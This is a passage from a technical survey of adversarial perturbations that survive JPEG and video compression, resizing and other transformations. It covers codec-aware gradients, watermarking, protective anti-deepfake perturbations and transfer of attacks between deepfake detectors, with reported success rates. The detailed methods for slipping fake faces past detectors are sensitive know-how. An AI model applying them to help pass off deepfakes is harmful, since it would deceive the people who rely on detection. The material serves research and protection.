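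The tests used ImageNet photographs that were actually uploaded: 200 to Facebook, 100 to WeChat and 50 to QQ, the last two being messaging services. The next table shows the share of images that a VGG-19 classifier misclassified after sharing, for iterative gradient-sign attacks. JPEGR is Shin and Song's approach, which optimises through the cubic JPEG alone. ComModel is an earlier network that imitates the platform without a separate JPEG layer.

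| Attack computed through | Facebook, budget 1/255 | WeChat, budget 3/255 | QQ, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary attack) | 45% | 20% | 8% |
| ComModel | 64.5% | 39% | 26% |
| JPEGR | 89.5% | 58% | 26% |
| Network and cubic JPEG | 93% | 64% | 60% |

On Facebook and WeChat, the cubic JPEG alone accounts for most of the improvement. The full simulation adds 3.5 points on Facebook, or seven images out of 200. It makes a large difference only on QQ, where the 34-point gap comes from 17 images. The JPEG layer also contributed more than the rest of the network in a test against the classifier ResNet-50 on Facebook. The network without the layer raised success from 43.5% to 60.5%, and adding the layer raised it to 88.5%.

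The full simulation has a clearer advantage on images that haven't been shared. On the photographs meant for Facebook, it fooled VGG-19 99% of the time before upload, compared with 68.5% for JPEGR. The gap is probably due more to the objective's term for the unshared image than to the more accurate simulation.

An imitation does not have to match the platform's output pixel for pixel. The full simulation had a mean squared error of 6.85, or a typical error of about 2.6 levels, although the perturbations changed no pixel by more than one level. A smaller error also does not guarantee a better attack. ComModel had a lower mean squared error than JPEGR, 8.31 against 9.94, but its perturbations survived Facebook much less often. For an attack, the imitation has to respond to small changes in roughly the way the platform does, and average pixel error measures this poorly.

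Knowing the platform mattered a great deal. Perturbations computed through the Facebook simulation succeeded on 93% of images after Facebook but on only 25% after WeChat and 26% after QQ, where the ordinary attack with the same budget succeeded on 19.5% and 21%. Compressing the images again as JPEGs at quality 75 after Facebook also reduced the success rate against ResNet-50 from 88.5% to 39.5%. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for a very small perturbation, kept more of its gain on a different platform. When computed for Facebook, it succeeded on 46.5% of images after QQ, compared with 12% for the ordinary version. The ordinary version moves an image just past the decision boundary, so having to fool the classifier on a second version of the image probably adds a useful margin whichever platform is simulated.

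### Straight-through JPEG inside EOT

*MetaCloak-JPEG* combines the straight-through estimator with EOT to protect portraits from DreamBooth. At each step, it averages gradients over four random transformations, most of which include JPEG. The minimum JPEG quality falls from 95 to 50 over the first half of the optimisation, so that harsh rounding does not disrupt the early steps.

In 2017, Shin and Song routed gradients through JPEG to make perturbations robust. Aneja and colleagues did the same in 2021, although the later *MetaCloak-JPEG* describes itself as the first to do so. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the identity function's gradient in place of JPEG's to attack defences that compress their input.

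As evidence for its estimator, *MetaCloak-JPEG* reports gradients of zero through ordinary JPEG and of between 10⁴ and 10⁹ through its own version, with the smallest at the lowest quality. But the estimator guarantees a non-zero gradient by construction, so this doesn't show that the gradient points in a useful direction. The variation can't come from the JPEG layer either, because the quantisation steps cancel and the layer passes on a gradient of the same size at every quality. The estimator therefore doesn't by itself reveal which frequencies survive, although the paper argues that it does. The transformation distribution also includes blurring, which favours low frequencies and could explain the shift towards them.

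The measured results in *MetaCloak-JPEG* come from four face images. A score combining the direction and size of the perturbation left after compression reached 91.3%, against a baseline of about 35%. The other measure is the image generator's denoising loss, which is its error in reconstructing the portrait from a noisy version, and a higher loss is meant to indicate better protection. On this measure, *MetaCloak-JPEG* beat an earlier protective method, PhotoGuard, at all nine JPEG qualities. But *MetaCloak-JPEG*'s perturbations directly maximise the denoising loss, while PhotoGuard's maximise a different quantity. *MetaCloak-JPEG*'s lead was also largest at quality 100, where JPEG does the least damage, so the comparison can't show that the lead comes from robustness to JPEG.

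*MetaCloak-JPEG* shows that one can run EOT through JPEG using a straight-through step, but gives little idea of how much this helps. It reports no tests that remove the step or run DreamBooth on the protected portraits. The main results table still has an instruction beneath it to fill in the exact numbers.

### Gradients that belong to another frame

For video, the substitutes face a problem that does not exist in JPEG. Write p for the encoder's prediction of a block in frame t, copied from an earlier decoded frame, and R for the transform, rounding and inverse transform of the residual. The decoded block is

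x̂ₜ = p + R(xₜ − p)

If R has slope R′, a small change in frame t changes the decoded block by R′ times as much, and a small change in the prediction changes it by 1 − R′ times as much. The straight-through estimator sets R′ to 1, so all of the gradient goes to frame t and none to the frame that supplied the prediction.

When the encoder skips the block, the decoded block is p, the opposite of what the estimator assumes. An attack using the estimator would therefore keep adjusting pixels that never reach the detector. This error matters less if the perturbation hardly changes between frames. An attacker could in principle record the encoder's choices in a real run, hold them fixed and backpropagate through the copying, although the choices may change as the perturbation does.

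### What video watermarking adds

Research on video watermarking has dealt with this problem because an extractor has to read the watermark's bits after compression. Bit accuracy is the share of bits the extractor recovers correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024), in *Video Seal*, train an embedder, which adds the pattern, together with the extractor. They run the real H.264 encoder on the marked video x and apply the straight-through estimator to the codec as a whole:

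y = x + stop(T(x) − x)

where T is the codec and "stop" means that the gradient calculation treats the bracket as a constant. The extractor therefore sees the genuine compressed frames, while the gradient returns to the embedder as if there had been no compression. During training the CRF varied between 9 and 27.

Adding H.264 to the training raised bit accuracy after compression without making the pattern more visible, provided the network had first trained on still images. The gain was greatest at a CRF of 40 or 50. This gain alone doesn't show that the gradient estimator works, because the extractor also learns from compressed video and needs no gradient through the codec to do so. Fernandez and colleagues tested this indirectly by introducing compression in some runs only at the end, when the embedder was frozen and only the extractor could change. They found no significant difference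 from runs that included compression throughout, though starting early seemed slightly better. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training the extractor, which an attacker can't do because the detector is fixed.

Patterns trained without a video codec can also survive video compression. TrustMark, a watermark for still images, had a bit accuracy of 87% over a range of video compression settings, compared with 85% for Video Seal, which carried about the same number of bits. TrustMark's pattern was stronger, so the two results are not quite comparable. Video Seal was more robust when compression was combined with cropping and brightness changes.

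In *LVMark*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a small network to imitate H.264, using short clips compressed at a CRF of 23. The network's filters extend over time as well as space. They then froze the network and trained a watermark for AI-generated videos through it. Training through the network raised bit accuracy at a CRF of 24 from 94.2% to 98.2% for videos from the generator Open-Sora, and from 95.9% to 99.8% for videos from DynamiCrafter. Reading the bits from low instead of high frequencies had a larger effect, raising accuracy on Open-Sora from 85.9% to 94.2% with no H.264 in training.

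They also trained a version with the straight-through estimator:

| Generator and training method | No compression | H.264, CRF 30 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora, straight-through | 97.92% | 95.54% | 2.38 |
| Open-Sora, imitation network | 99.81% | 97.32% | 2.49 |
| DynamiCrafter, straight-through | 98.78% | 96.13% | 2.65 |
| DynamiCrafter, imitation network | 99.98% | 98.05% | 1.93 |

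The imitation network does better in every case, but most of its lead is present even without compression. On Open-Sora, the straight-through version lost slightly less under compression than the imitation network did. The straight-through estimator seems to have made training less effective overall, rather than specifically against H.264.

A test of gradient stability by Jang and colleagues supports this reading. The length of the gradient fluctuated strongly during training with the straight-through estimator, but much less with the imitation network. Such fluctuations disturb network training because the length affects the size of each update. A gradient-sign attack ignores the length, so only the stability of the direction matters, and their plot does not show that.

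A network that imitates a codec to provide smooth gradients can also make the pictures too smooth. Xu and Bajić (2026), in *Differentiable Proxy Learning for Adaptive Quantization Control in H.264 Video Coding*, are unusual in measuring how faithfully their network reproduces the codec. They modelled only frames that H.264 codes without prediction from other frames. With one quantisation parameter for the whole image, the network needed 4.75% fewer bits than the real codec for the same quality. When the parameter varied from macroblock to macroblock, the discrepancy grew to 15%. At low bitrates, the network's pictures were noticeably smoother than those from real H.264, with weaker block edges and more averaged textures.

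Their network was still good enough to train a second network that chooses the quantisation parameter for each macroblock. With the real codec, those choices saved up to 17% of the bits at equal accuracy in a task that labels the objects in an image. But that training depends on how the output responds to a change in the quantisation parameter, whereas an attack depends on how it responds when pixels change by a few levels. A network that imitates the codec but averages textures may remove a perturbation that real rounding would have kept or even amplified, and an attacker would then abandon patterns that work.

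The remaining approach is to leave the codec out of training and imitate its visible effects. *COVER* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a watermark on random chains of blurring, resizing, coarser colour, reduced precision and artificial block edges, all of which act within a single frame. The paper then tests the watermark on 500 generated videos, using real H.264, H.265, AV1 and VP9 encoders at three strengths each. Bit accuracy averaged 93.7%, 2.7 points above the best earlier method, and was 73.7% at the worst setting. Hand-made substitutes can therefore prepare a signal for codecs that were not used in training. But the figures do not isolate how much the substitutes contribute, because COVER also hides its bits in the internal representation of a video-generating network, which already favours the coarse structure that codecs preserve.

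### From watermarks to perturbations

Some of these findings should also apply to perturbations because they concern the codec rather than the system that reads the signal. Low-frequency patterns survive better, and the rounding affects a pattern the same way whatever its purpose. COVER's results also make it plausible that the blurring and resizing used by Hussain and colleagues help a perturbation survive H.264 as well as MJPEG.

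The accuracy figures for watermarking do not carry over to adversarial examples. A watermark extractor is trained to recover the patterns that survive compression, can average over many frames, and in LVMark also has an error-correcting code to repair wrong bits. The embedder can choose whichever patterns suit the extractor, while an attacker has to find patterns that an existing detector is sensitive to. If those patterns are mostly fine detail, they will not survive compression even if the attacker can compute exact gradients through the codec.

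The ranking of the estimator and the imitation network is also uncertain because watermark training and attacks tolerate different errors in the gradient. Watermark training averages over thousands of videos, so random errors partly cancel, but a consistent bias does not. An attack works on one video for perhaps a hundred steps, so random errors cancel less. But the attacker can check every candidate against the real encoder and discard those that fail, so an attack can tolerate a biased gradient better than watermark training that uses only an imitation.

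None of the attacks on detectors described earlier computed a gradient through a codec, so they leave this question open. Running a real encoder inside EOT would also be slow, because every sample must be encoded separately at every step. Fernandez and colleagues already attribute instability in their training to slow compression and the small batches that fit in memory.

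## Choosing the transformations

An attacker who uses EOT and can compute gradients through a codec still has to choose how often to sample the codec and which other transformations to sample, and these choices affect the result. The attack in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) averages over copies that look as if they were photographed from random angles. Its average success rate rose from 76.2% to 82.9% as the limit on the distortion increased from 0.1 to 0.6, then fell to 78.1% at 0.9. Mixing in one other kind of transformation gave 85.5%. Mixing in three gave 85.2% with the same number of copies, so using more kinds did not help.

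### Average, weighted average and worst case

Suppose the list contains K kinds of transformation, such as blurring, cropping and JPEG compression. Let Lᵢ(δ) be the average loss of the perturbation δ under kind i, where a lower loss is better for the attacker. Within the L∞ budget, the attacker can then pursue one of three aims:

| Aim | Objective |
|---|---|
| Uniform average | minimise (1/K) · Σᵢ Lᵢ(δ) |
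| Weighted average | minimise Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ(δ), with weights wᵢ that add up to 1 |
| Worst case | minimise maxᵢ Lᵢ(δ) |

EOT allows any weights on the transformations, but in practice people often use equal ones. Unequal weights make sense if the attacker knows how often each transformation occurs. Optimizing for the worst case instead of the average requires only a list of the transformations. This suits someone who perturbs their own photograph to protect it from deepfakes, because the person making the deepfake can choose how to process the photograph first.

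Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the attacker draws up the list of transformations. The earlier two-pixel detector's score for "real" is 6 times the first pixel value minus the second. The platform now leaves the image alone, brightens it, darkens it, or replaces both pixels with their average, each with equal probability. Brightening and darkening shift both pixels by a constant, so they do not change how much a perturbation adds to the score.

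| What the platform does | Gain from (+ε, −ε) | Gain from (+ε, +ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7ε | 5ε |
| Brightens | 7ε | 5ε |
| Darkens | 7ε | 5ε |
| Averages the pixels | 0 | 5ε |
| Mean | 5.25ε | 5ε |
| Worst case | 0 | 5ε |

The perturbation (+ε, −ε) has the best mean but gains nothing when the platform averages the pixels. If the label changes at a gain of 4ε, (+ε, −ε) fails in one of the four cases and (+ε, +ε) never fails. When the list contains only "nothing" and "averages", as in the earlier example, (+ε, +ε) has the higher uniform average. Adding the two harmless entries reversed the choice because it cut the weight of pixel averaging from a half to a quarter.

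The worst-case objective picks (+ε, +ε) from either list, though as before, that choice never works if the label changes only at 6ε. A single transformation that no perturbation can survive would also dominate the maximum, and the attacker would use the whole budget trying to overcome it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, combine the aims in one formula:

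minimise over δ, maximise over w: Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ(δ) − (γ/2) · ‖w − 1/K‖²

The last term penalises unequal weights. A γ near zero gives the worst-case problem, and a very large γ gives the uniform average. Their algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the perturbation and a step that shifts weight towards the transformations with the highest loss.

Wang and colleagues tested the method against equal weighting on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used four classifiers and six versions of each image: the original, two flips, a crop and two changes of brightness. Averaged over the classifiers, the share of images misclassified in all six versions rose from 61.4% under equal weights to 67.1%, a gain of 5.7 percentage points that they report as a relative improvement of 9.39%. The attack was slightly weaker on the untransformed images, where the classifiers' accuracy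 rose by about one percentage point. None of the six versions involved compression.

### Which transformations cover for others

The most systematic comparison of transformations concerns the protective perturbations that people add to their own photographs. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, consider a model F that puts the face from photograph x into another picture. They assume white-box access to F and look for the perturbation that maximises

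E[ ‖F(t(x + δ)) − F(x)‖² ]

so that the swap made from the processed, protected photograph differs as much as possible from an ordinary one. They score the outcome by identity similarity, the cosine similarity that a face-recognition network finds between the swapped face and the person in the photograph. Lower values mean better protection.

They chose 30 transformations, each in nine strengths where strength applies:

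| Category | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Noise | normal, uniform, speckle, Poisson, salt, pepper |
| Colour space | changes in HSV, Lab, XYZ and YUV, mixing with grey |
| Blur | box, median, motion, Gaussian |
| Stylisation | brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, gamma, solarising, sharpening |
| Compression | JPEG, a Fourier-based method, reduced precision |
| Geometry | affine, crop, horizontal flip, vertical flip, swirl |

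For each transformation, they ran EOT on that transformation alone, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale), and tested the perturbations under all 30 transformations. The tests used 1,000 pairs of faces and the face-swapping model SimSwap. Without protection, identity similarity averaged about 0.52.

| Perturbation computed for | Tested under | Identity similarity |
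|---|---|---|
| Noise | Noise | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Noise | Blur | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| Box blur | Blur, noise, colour changes | 0.24 to 0.38 |
| Horizontal flip | Other transformations | 0.44 to 0.53 |
| Hue | All (average) | 0.47 |

A perturbation computed under box blur also holds up under noise, but the reverse is not true. This is probably because blurring leaves the optimiser only coarse, low-frequency patterns to work with, and added noise does not remove those. A perturbation computed under noise can rely on fine patterns, which blurring then erases. Motion and Gaussian blur carried over about as well as box blur, but median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, did not.

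After a vertical flip, identity similarity was only 0.07, but an upside-down face ruins the swap with or without a perturbation, so the low score isn't evidence of protection.

Most perturbations computed for other transformations hardly protected at all after JPEG, leaving identity similarity above 0.5, although they worked better after the other two forms of compression. An attacker or protector who expects JPEG should therefore include it in the optimisation. The 30 transformations do not include resizing. Blur is the closest, since resizing also smooths the image, and the blurs were among the hardest tests for perturbations optimised without any blur.

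### Learning the distribution

Yao and colleagues conclude that uniform sampling wastes effort on transformations that teach the perturbation little. Their alternative, Expectation Over Learned distribution of Transformation (EOLT), trains a neural network to choose the weights for each photograph. They call it the policy network. Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy network takes a clean photograph as input and outputs a probability for every combination of transformation and strength. With 30 transformations and nine strengths, that makes 270 probabilities.
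2. The algorithm draws ten lists of six combinations each. A cap of 1/6 on any single probability stops the network from settling on a few favourites.
3. For each list, it computes a perturbation by taking a single gradient-sign step.
4. It applies a set of validation transformations to each of the ten perturbed photographs and runs the face swap. The reward for a list is the mean squared difference between these swaps and the swap from the clean photograph.
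5. It subtracts the average reward of the ten lists from each reward. The network then makes lists with a positive remainder more likely and the others less likely.

Step 5 uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. It requires only the rewards and the probabilities of the lists, not a gradient through the random draws. If two lists earn rewards of 0.10 and 0.18 and the average is 0.14, the network lowers the probability of the first list and raises that of the second. The two updates have equal weight because each reward is 0.04 from the average.

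For each new photograph to be protected, the network produces the transformation probabilities once. An ordinary EOT attack then uses them to sample new transformations at each of 150 steps, with a step size of 0.01 and the same budget of 0.05.

Although EOLT focuses on difficult transformations, its reward is a plain average over the validation set. It therefore uses a weighted average to improve a uniform one, and has no protection against the worst case. The network also learns from perturbations after only one step, while the finished perturbations require 150.

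### What the learned weights gained

The comparison covered unprotected photographs, a plain iterative attack (PGD), uniform EOT, and DF-RAP, an earlier protective method that optimises through a network trained to imitate compression on social media. These are the identity similarities for photographs that the policy network had not met in training:

| Processing | None | PGD | DF-RAP | Uniform EOT | EOLT |
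|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.534 | 0.192 | 0.284 | 0.304 | 0.181 |
| Noise | 0.495 | 0.355 | 0.387 | 0.359 | 0.258 |
| Colour space | 0.494 | 0.310 | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.239 |
| Blur | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.489 | 0.297 | 0.234 |
| Stylisation | 0.473 | 0.304 | 0.326 | 0.312 | 0.212 |
| Compression | 0.498 | 0.366 | 0.359 | 0.322 | 0.236 |
| Geometry | 0.438 | 0.363 | 0.371 | 0.293 | 0.255 |
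| All transformations | 0.482 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.322 | 0.238 |

The headline figure of 26% higher average robustness is a relative fall in similarity from 0.322 to 0.238, or 0.084 in absolute terms. The table does not measure how often the protection works, so the figure does not mean that it works 26 percentage points more often.

The paper also claims gains of up to 30% "on challenging transformation categories". This is also a relative fall, from 0.304 to 0.212, and it was for stylisation, where the best rival was plain PGD. But stylisation was not a hard category, since perturbations computed for other transformations mostly carried over to it. In the categories where they did not carry over well, the relative gains were smaller, at 21% for blur and 13% for geometry. The gain for compression was 27%, though that figure averages JPEG with the two easier methods.

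Uniform EOT did slightly worse than PGD under noise, colour changes and stylisation, and much worse on untouched photographs. A broad distribution usually causes this kind of loss when the budget is fixed. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) regard the loss as inevitable in *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*. On SimSwap, they found that PGD changed the output most for unprocessed photographs, with a mean squared error of 0.044 against 0.024 for DF-RAP. After processing, PGD kept about 73% of its effect and DF-RAP 92%. EOLT is a counterexample to at least the strong form of the claim, because it beat PGD even on untouched photographs.

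That result is odd because PGD optimises only for the untouched photograph, so a perturbation also optimised for 30 transformations should not beat it. EOLT's large lead over EOT in the main comparison is odd too. Both methods had all 30 transformations available, and the test score is the plain average over them, which uniform EOT aims to optimise. If both attacks found the best possible perturbation, learned weights could hardly win by so much. Part of the explanation may be that the attacks maximise pixel differences while the score measures identity. Samples with a lot of blur also probably give the optimiser steadier gradients, in which case EOLT improves the search more than the objective. Yao and colleagues do not say how many copies each method averaged per step, so extra sampling could also have contributed.

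The learned probabilities are plausible. The network favoured Gaussian blur and uniform noise and gave almost no weight to solarising and hue changes, which is consistent with the carry-over tests.

Two further experiments tested transformations that were left out of the optimisation. In the first, the test transformations were new but came from categories already used, and EOLT reached 0.281 and uniform EOT 0.380. In the second, which was harder, the optimisation used only blur and stylisation, while the tests used colour changes and compression. EOLT reached 0.280, PGD 0.335 and uniform EOT 0.364, so averaging over the wrong transformations was worse than not averaging. The comparison slightly favours EOLT, because its rewards came from noise and geometric changes that uniform EOT never used.

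Most of the ablations vary settings that had little effect. Three network architectures gave overall similarities between 0.238 and 0.243. Learning rates from 0.1 to 0.0001 gave 0.238 to 0.263, with the best result at 0.001. The cap on probabilities mattered more. A lower cap made the samples too alike, and a higher one let the distribution collapse. The ablations don't include a version with one learned distribution for all photographs, which would show whether the network needs the photograph as input.

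The paper gives no running times, but the number of face swaps can be roughly estimated from its settings. With ten lists per photograph and 30 validation transformations, computing the rewards alone takes 300 face swaps per photograph, or 1.5 million over five passes through 1,000 photographs. This computation is done only once. Protecting a new photograph then takes about as much computation as EOT does, except that uniform EOT stopped improving after 50 steps and EOLT after about 150.

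### Surviving compression is not enough

A perturbation that survives compression may still fail when someone resizes the picture. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* on 100 portraits with DF-RAP and with Anti-Forgery, a method that perturbs colours. They edited each protected portrait with the model StarGAN and used SSIM to measure how closely the result resembled an edit of the clean one. An SSIM of 1 means the two edits are identical, so a low value means that the protection worked.

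| Processing before the edit | DF-RAP | Anti-Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513 | 0.842 |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 0.676 | 0.894 |
| Reduction to half size | 0.853 | 0.893 |
| JPEG, then half size | 0.881 | 0.892 |

DF-RAP kept a good part of its effect after JPEG compression, as its design intended, but lost most of it when the image was shrunk. After both operations, it was hardly better than Anti-Forgery. But FaceLock, which Sun and colleagues tested against a different editing model, kept most of its protection after both operations, going from 0.520 to 0.602.

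A perturbation can also survive the processing and still fail to fool the detector. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, describe two such problems from ImageCLEF 2026, a research competition in which teams generated fake faces and tried to get detectors to accept them. Kim et al. allowed changes of up to 2/255 and optimised against 12 detectors at once.

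Kim and colleagues first blurred the perturbation to confine it to low frequencies. This worked against detectors that analyse frequencies, but had a 0% success rate against a detector built on SRM filters. These filters, developed to find hidden messages in images, suppress the visible content and keep the fine noise, where manipulation may leave traces. A simple filter of this kind subtracts the average of each pixel's left and right neighbours from the pixel itself. It keeps only 8% of a wave with a period of 16 pixels, but doubles a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. The blur therefore removed nearly everything in the perturbation that the detector could respond to. The final attack, which replaced the blur with a differentiable JPEG step, got 83.4% of 1,002 images past this detector.

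Optimising for compression tends to push perturbations towards coarse patterns, as it did in *MetaCloak-JPEG*. These patterns are the most likely to survive a codec, but the least likely to affect a detector that reads fine detail, so the advice to favour them has limits. A JPEG step in the optimisation handles this better than a blanket blur, because it lets the optimiser use whatever fine detail the codec keeps.

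The other problem was that Kim and colleagues had computed their perturbations for whole images, and these became less effective when a detector cropped the image to the face before analysing it. Some detectors were still fooled, but others recovered sharply. The team could not find perturbations within 2/255 that worked on both the whole image and the crop, and called the task "structurally infeasible".

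That verdict may be too general. In *Unlearnable Faces*, Oh, Park and Lee (2026) met the same failure with perturbations meant to make photographs useless for training a face recogniser, and largely fixed it. They pasted faces of 50 people into larger scenes, then cropped and resized them as a recogniser would. A recogniser trained on clean photographs identified 71.1% of test faces. Perturbations computed for the whole picture lowered this only to 70.3%, and confining them to the face lowered it to 25.4%. When Oh and colleagues computed the gradient through the crop and the resizing, accuracy fell to 2.3%, close to guessing. The share of the perturbation's energy at frequencies that resizing preserves rose from 33% to 93%.

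Their task was easier because the budget was 8/255, four times as large, and the perturbation had to work only on the crop, not on the whole picture as well. The attack of Hussain and colleagues avoids the problem in the same way, as long as the next detector draws nearly the same box.

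## Why averaging over transformations helps attacks transfer

An attacker who computes a perturbation on one detector to fool another has much the same problem as one facing an unknown codec, because the frame will go through processing the attacker cannot inspect. EOT helps in both cases. Detectors crop and resize faces differently, so a new detector is partly a new image transformation. Averaging gradients over altered copies also makes the perturbation depend less on accidental features of one network, which would help even if all detectors prepared their input identically.

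### A new detector as a new transformation

A detector's score for a frame x is f(p(x)), where p finds, crops, resizes and normalises the face, and f is the neural network. If the target detector used the same network as the source but a different p, transfer would be the same problem as surviving a platform's resizing. EOT would solve it to the extent that its transformation distribution covered the target's p.

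In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2021) point out that face finders draw different boxes and that the crops then go through different resizing, centre-cropping and normalisation. They also mention differences in data augmentation during training, but those change f rather than p.

Resizing alone can determine whether an attack transfers. Suppose two detectors receive the same 600-pixel face crop, and one reduces it to 380 pixels and the other to 300. A pattern that repeats every 3.5 pixels in the original crop will repeat every 2.2 pixels in the 380-pixel version. In the 300-pixel version it would have to repeat every 1.75 pixels, which is too fine for a pixel grid to represent, so the pattern is lost.

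Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, measured how a new transformation affects transferred attacks. They computed perturbations on three convolutional detectors and tested them on a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Their attack, in which language models choose and mix five methods, fooled the transformer on 44.3% of 713 low-quality fake images. When they resized each image slightly at random before classification and averaged five predictions, the rate fell to 27.6%. The rate for a version of AutoAttack fell from 19.6% to 9.4%. They did not test whether EOT would have restored the success rates.

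### Accidents of one network's gradient

A network's gradient can differ a great deal between two images that look the same, even when its predictions hardly change. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, suggested that this noise is bad for transfer. A simplified model shows why. Split the source's gradient into three parts at right angles to one another:

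- c, which the target's gradient also contains;
- w, which is peculiar to the source but stays the same when the image changes slightly;
- v, which is peculiar to the source and varies at random from one altered copy to the next.

Averaging over K copies preserves c and w and divides the squared length of v by K. If g is the target's gradient, the cosine between it and the averaged source gradient is

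|c|² / ( |g| · √(|c|² + |w|² + |v|²/K) )

For illustration, let the squared lengths of c, w and v be 1, 3 and 12, and that of g be 16.

| Copies averaged | Cosine with the target's gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.099 |
| 20 | 0.117 |
| Unlimited | 0.125 |

These values are small, but two random directions in an image with 196,608 pixel values would typically have a cosine of only about 0.002. Averaging over enough copies doubles the perturbation's effect on the target for the same step length.

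Wu and colleagues found the same rising pattern in real networks. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 levels to ImageNet photographs, averaged the source's gradients over the noisy copies, and measured the cosine between this average and the target's ordinary gradient. The mean cosine over 5,000 images rose steadily with the number of copies, both between two similar networks and between two quite different ones. For one image, they also split the source's ordinary gradient into a part along the averaged gradient and a remainder. A small change along either direction fooled the source. A small change along the averaged gradient also fooled the target, but even a large change along the remainder did not.

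They then compared attacks with the same L∞ budget, 15/255, and the same number of gradient computations, 100 per image. Across the 20 source-target pairs of five networks, the ordinary iterative attack fooled the target on an average of 47.4% of images, and the noise-averaged attack on 71.6%. The ordinary attack took 100 small steps and the averaged one 5 large steps, but this probably doesn't explain the gain. In another experiment, the ordinary attack took only 5 steps and transferred less well between DenseNet-121 and VGG-13, in both directions, than with 100.

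These tests gave images to the target without face detection or re-cropping, so differences in preprocessing cannot explain the improvement. Wu and colleagues note that their objective closely resembles EOT. It is in effect EOT with noise as the only transformation, although the target adds no noise.

### What no image transformation can reproduce

Averaging never removes w in the model above, because every altered copy goes through the same source network. It also gives the attacker no information about the part of g that is specific to the target, because the target detector has different weights, and cropping, blurring or compressing the image does not change the source network's weights to match.

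Averaging can make transfer worse. For the two-pixel detector used earlier, whose score for "real" is 6 times the first pixel value minus the second, EOT raises both pixels, while the ordinary attack raises the first and lowers the second. If the target's score is 2 times the first pixel value minus 5 times the second, the ordinary perturbation raises it by 7ε and the EOT perturbation lowers it by 3ε. The ordinary perturbation transfers better because both detectors give the second pixel a negative weight, which EOT loses by averaging.

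Research on transfer, including *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink*, sometimes describes the altered copies as an implicit ensemble, because each transformation followed by the source network acts like a slightly different model. The members of this ensemble still share all their weights, and results from Dong and colleagues indicate how much this matters. They computed perturbations on ImageNet classifiers and tested them on eight defended ones. Their strongest attack, which combined random resizing with gradient smoothing, had an average transfer rate of 41 to 61% with a single source network. With all four source networks together and the same perturbation budget, the rate was 82%. The additional networks improved transfer beyond what the transformations achieved with one network, but they required more gradient computations.

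The limit is much more severe for some deepfake detectors. In *MIG-COW*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) used a budget of 0.02, or about 5 levels, to attack 1,403 fake images from a competition. Their attack averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input image and combines them across detectors. It succeeded on 99.96% of images against the two source detectors, but on only 7.16% against the competition's two hidden detectors. It fooled one hidden detector, a vision transformer, on 3.5% of images. It fooled the other on only 10.8%, even though that detector and one of the source detectors both had DenseNet-121 in their names.

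### Four detectors from the DFDC

Neekhara and colleagues measured how much EOT helps attacks transfer between deepfake detectors. Their experiments appear to be the same as those in the 2021 journal version of the compression study, where it was unclear whether the success rates counted frames or videos. Neekhara and colleagues explicitly define the attack success rate as the share of videos whose correct label the perturbation flips.

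The 200 videos were the first 100 fakes and the first 100 real ones in the public DFDC validation set. The four detectors came from the three leading teams, and all classified single frames. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, and NTechLab both used EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, but with different face finders. Team WM's two detectors used XceptionNet and the smaller EfficientNet-B3, both with a face finder called RetinaFace.

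At each step, the EOT attack averaged over nine altered copies, three for each of these changes:

- a shift of up to 20 pixels along each axis;
- shrinking by a factor of 2 to 5 and enlarging again;
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 13 to 18 levels.

The shifts imitate differences in where face finders locate a face. The noise does not correspond to any step in the detectors' preprocessing, so if it helps, it probably does so by steadying the gradient. Wu and colleagues got their best results with noise of about the same strength, 15 to 20 levels depending on the source.

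Each cell below gives the share of videos misclassified with the plain attack, then with EOT. Size is defined as in the results for compressed video.

| Source detector | Size | Target: B7, Seferbekov | Target: B7, NTechLab | Target: XceptionNet, WM | Target: B3, WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B7, Seferbekov | 0.007 → 0.010 | (source) | 59.5 → 89.0% | 57.0 → 72.5% | 38.5 → 62.0% |
| B7, NTechLab | 0.013 → 0.018 | 94.0 → 99.0% | (source) | 66.5 → 72.0% | 49.5 → 76.5% |
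| XceptionNet, WM | 0.006 → 0.018 | 13.0 → 49.0% | 12.5 → 33.5% | (source) | 12.0 → 46.0% |
| B3, WM | 0.005 → 0.008 | 21.0 → 46.5% | 15.5 → 35.0% | 22.0 → 47.5% | (source) |

The average transfer rate over the twelve pairs rose from 38.4% to 60.7%, with increases of between 5 and 36 points for every pair. Both attacks succeeded on every video against the source detectors.

The choice of source detector made an even larger difference than EOT. Plain perturbations computed on NTechLab's detector fooled XceptionNet on 66.5% of videos, but those computed on XceptionNet fooled NTechLab's detector on only 12.5%. NTechLab's detector was the hardest to fool and needed a perturbation about twice as large as the others. Perturbations made for it were therefore often strong enough to fool the other detectors, while theirs were too weak to fool it. Size is unlikely to be the only cause, because Wu and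 colleagues found similar asymmetries between image classifiers under the same limit on perturbation size. Their iterative attack transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 on 58.7% of images and in the other direction on 15.9%.

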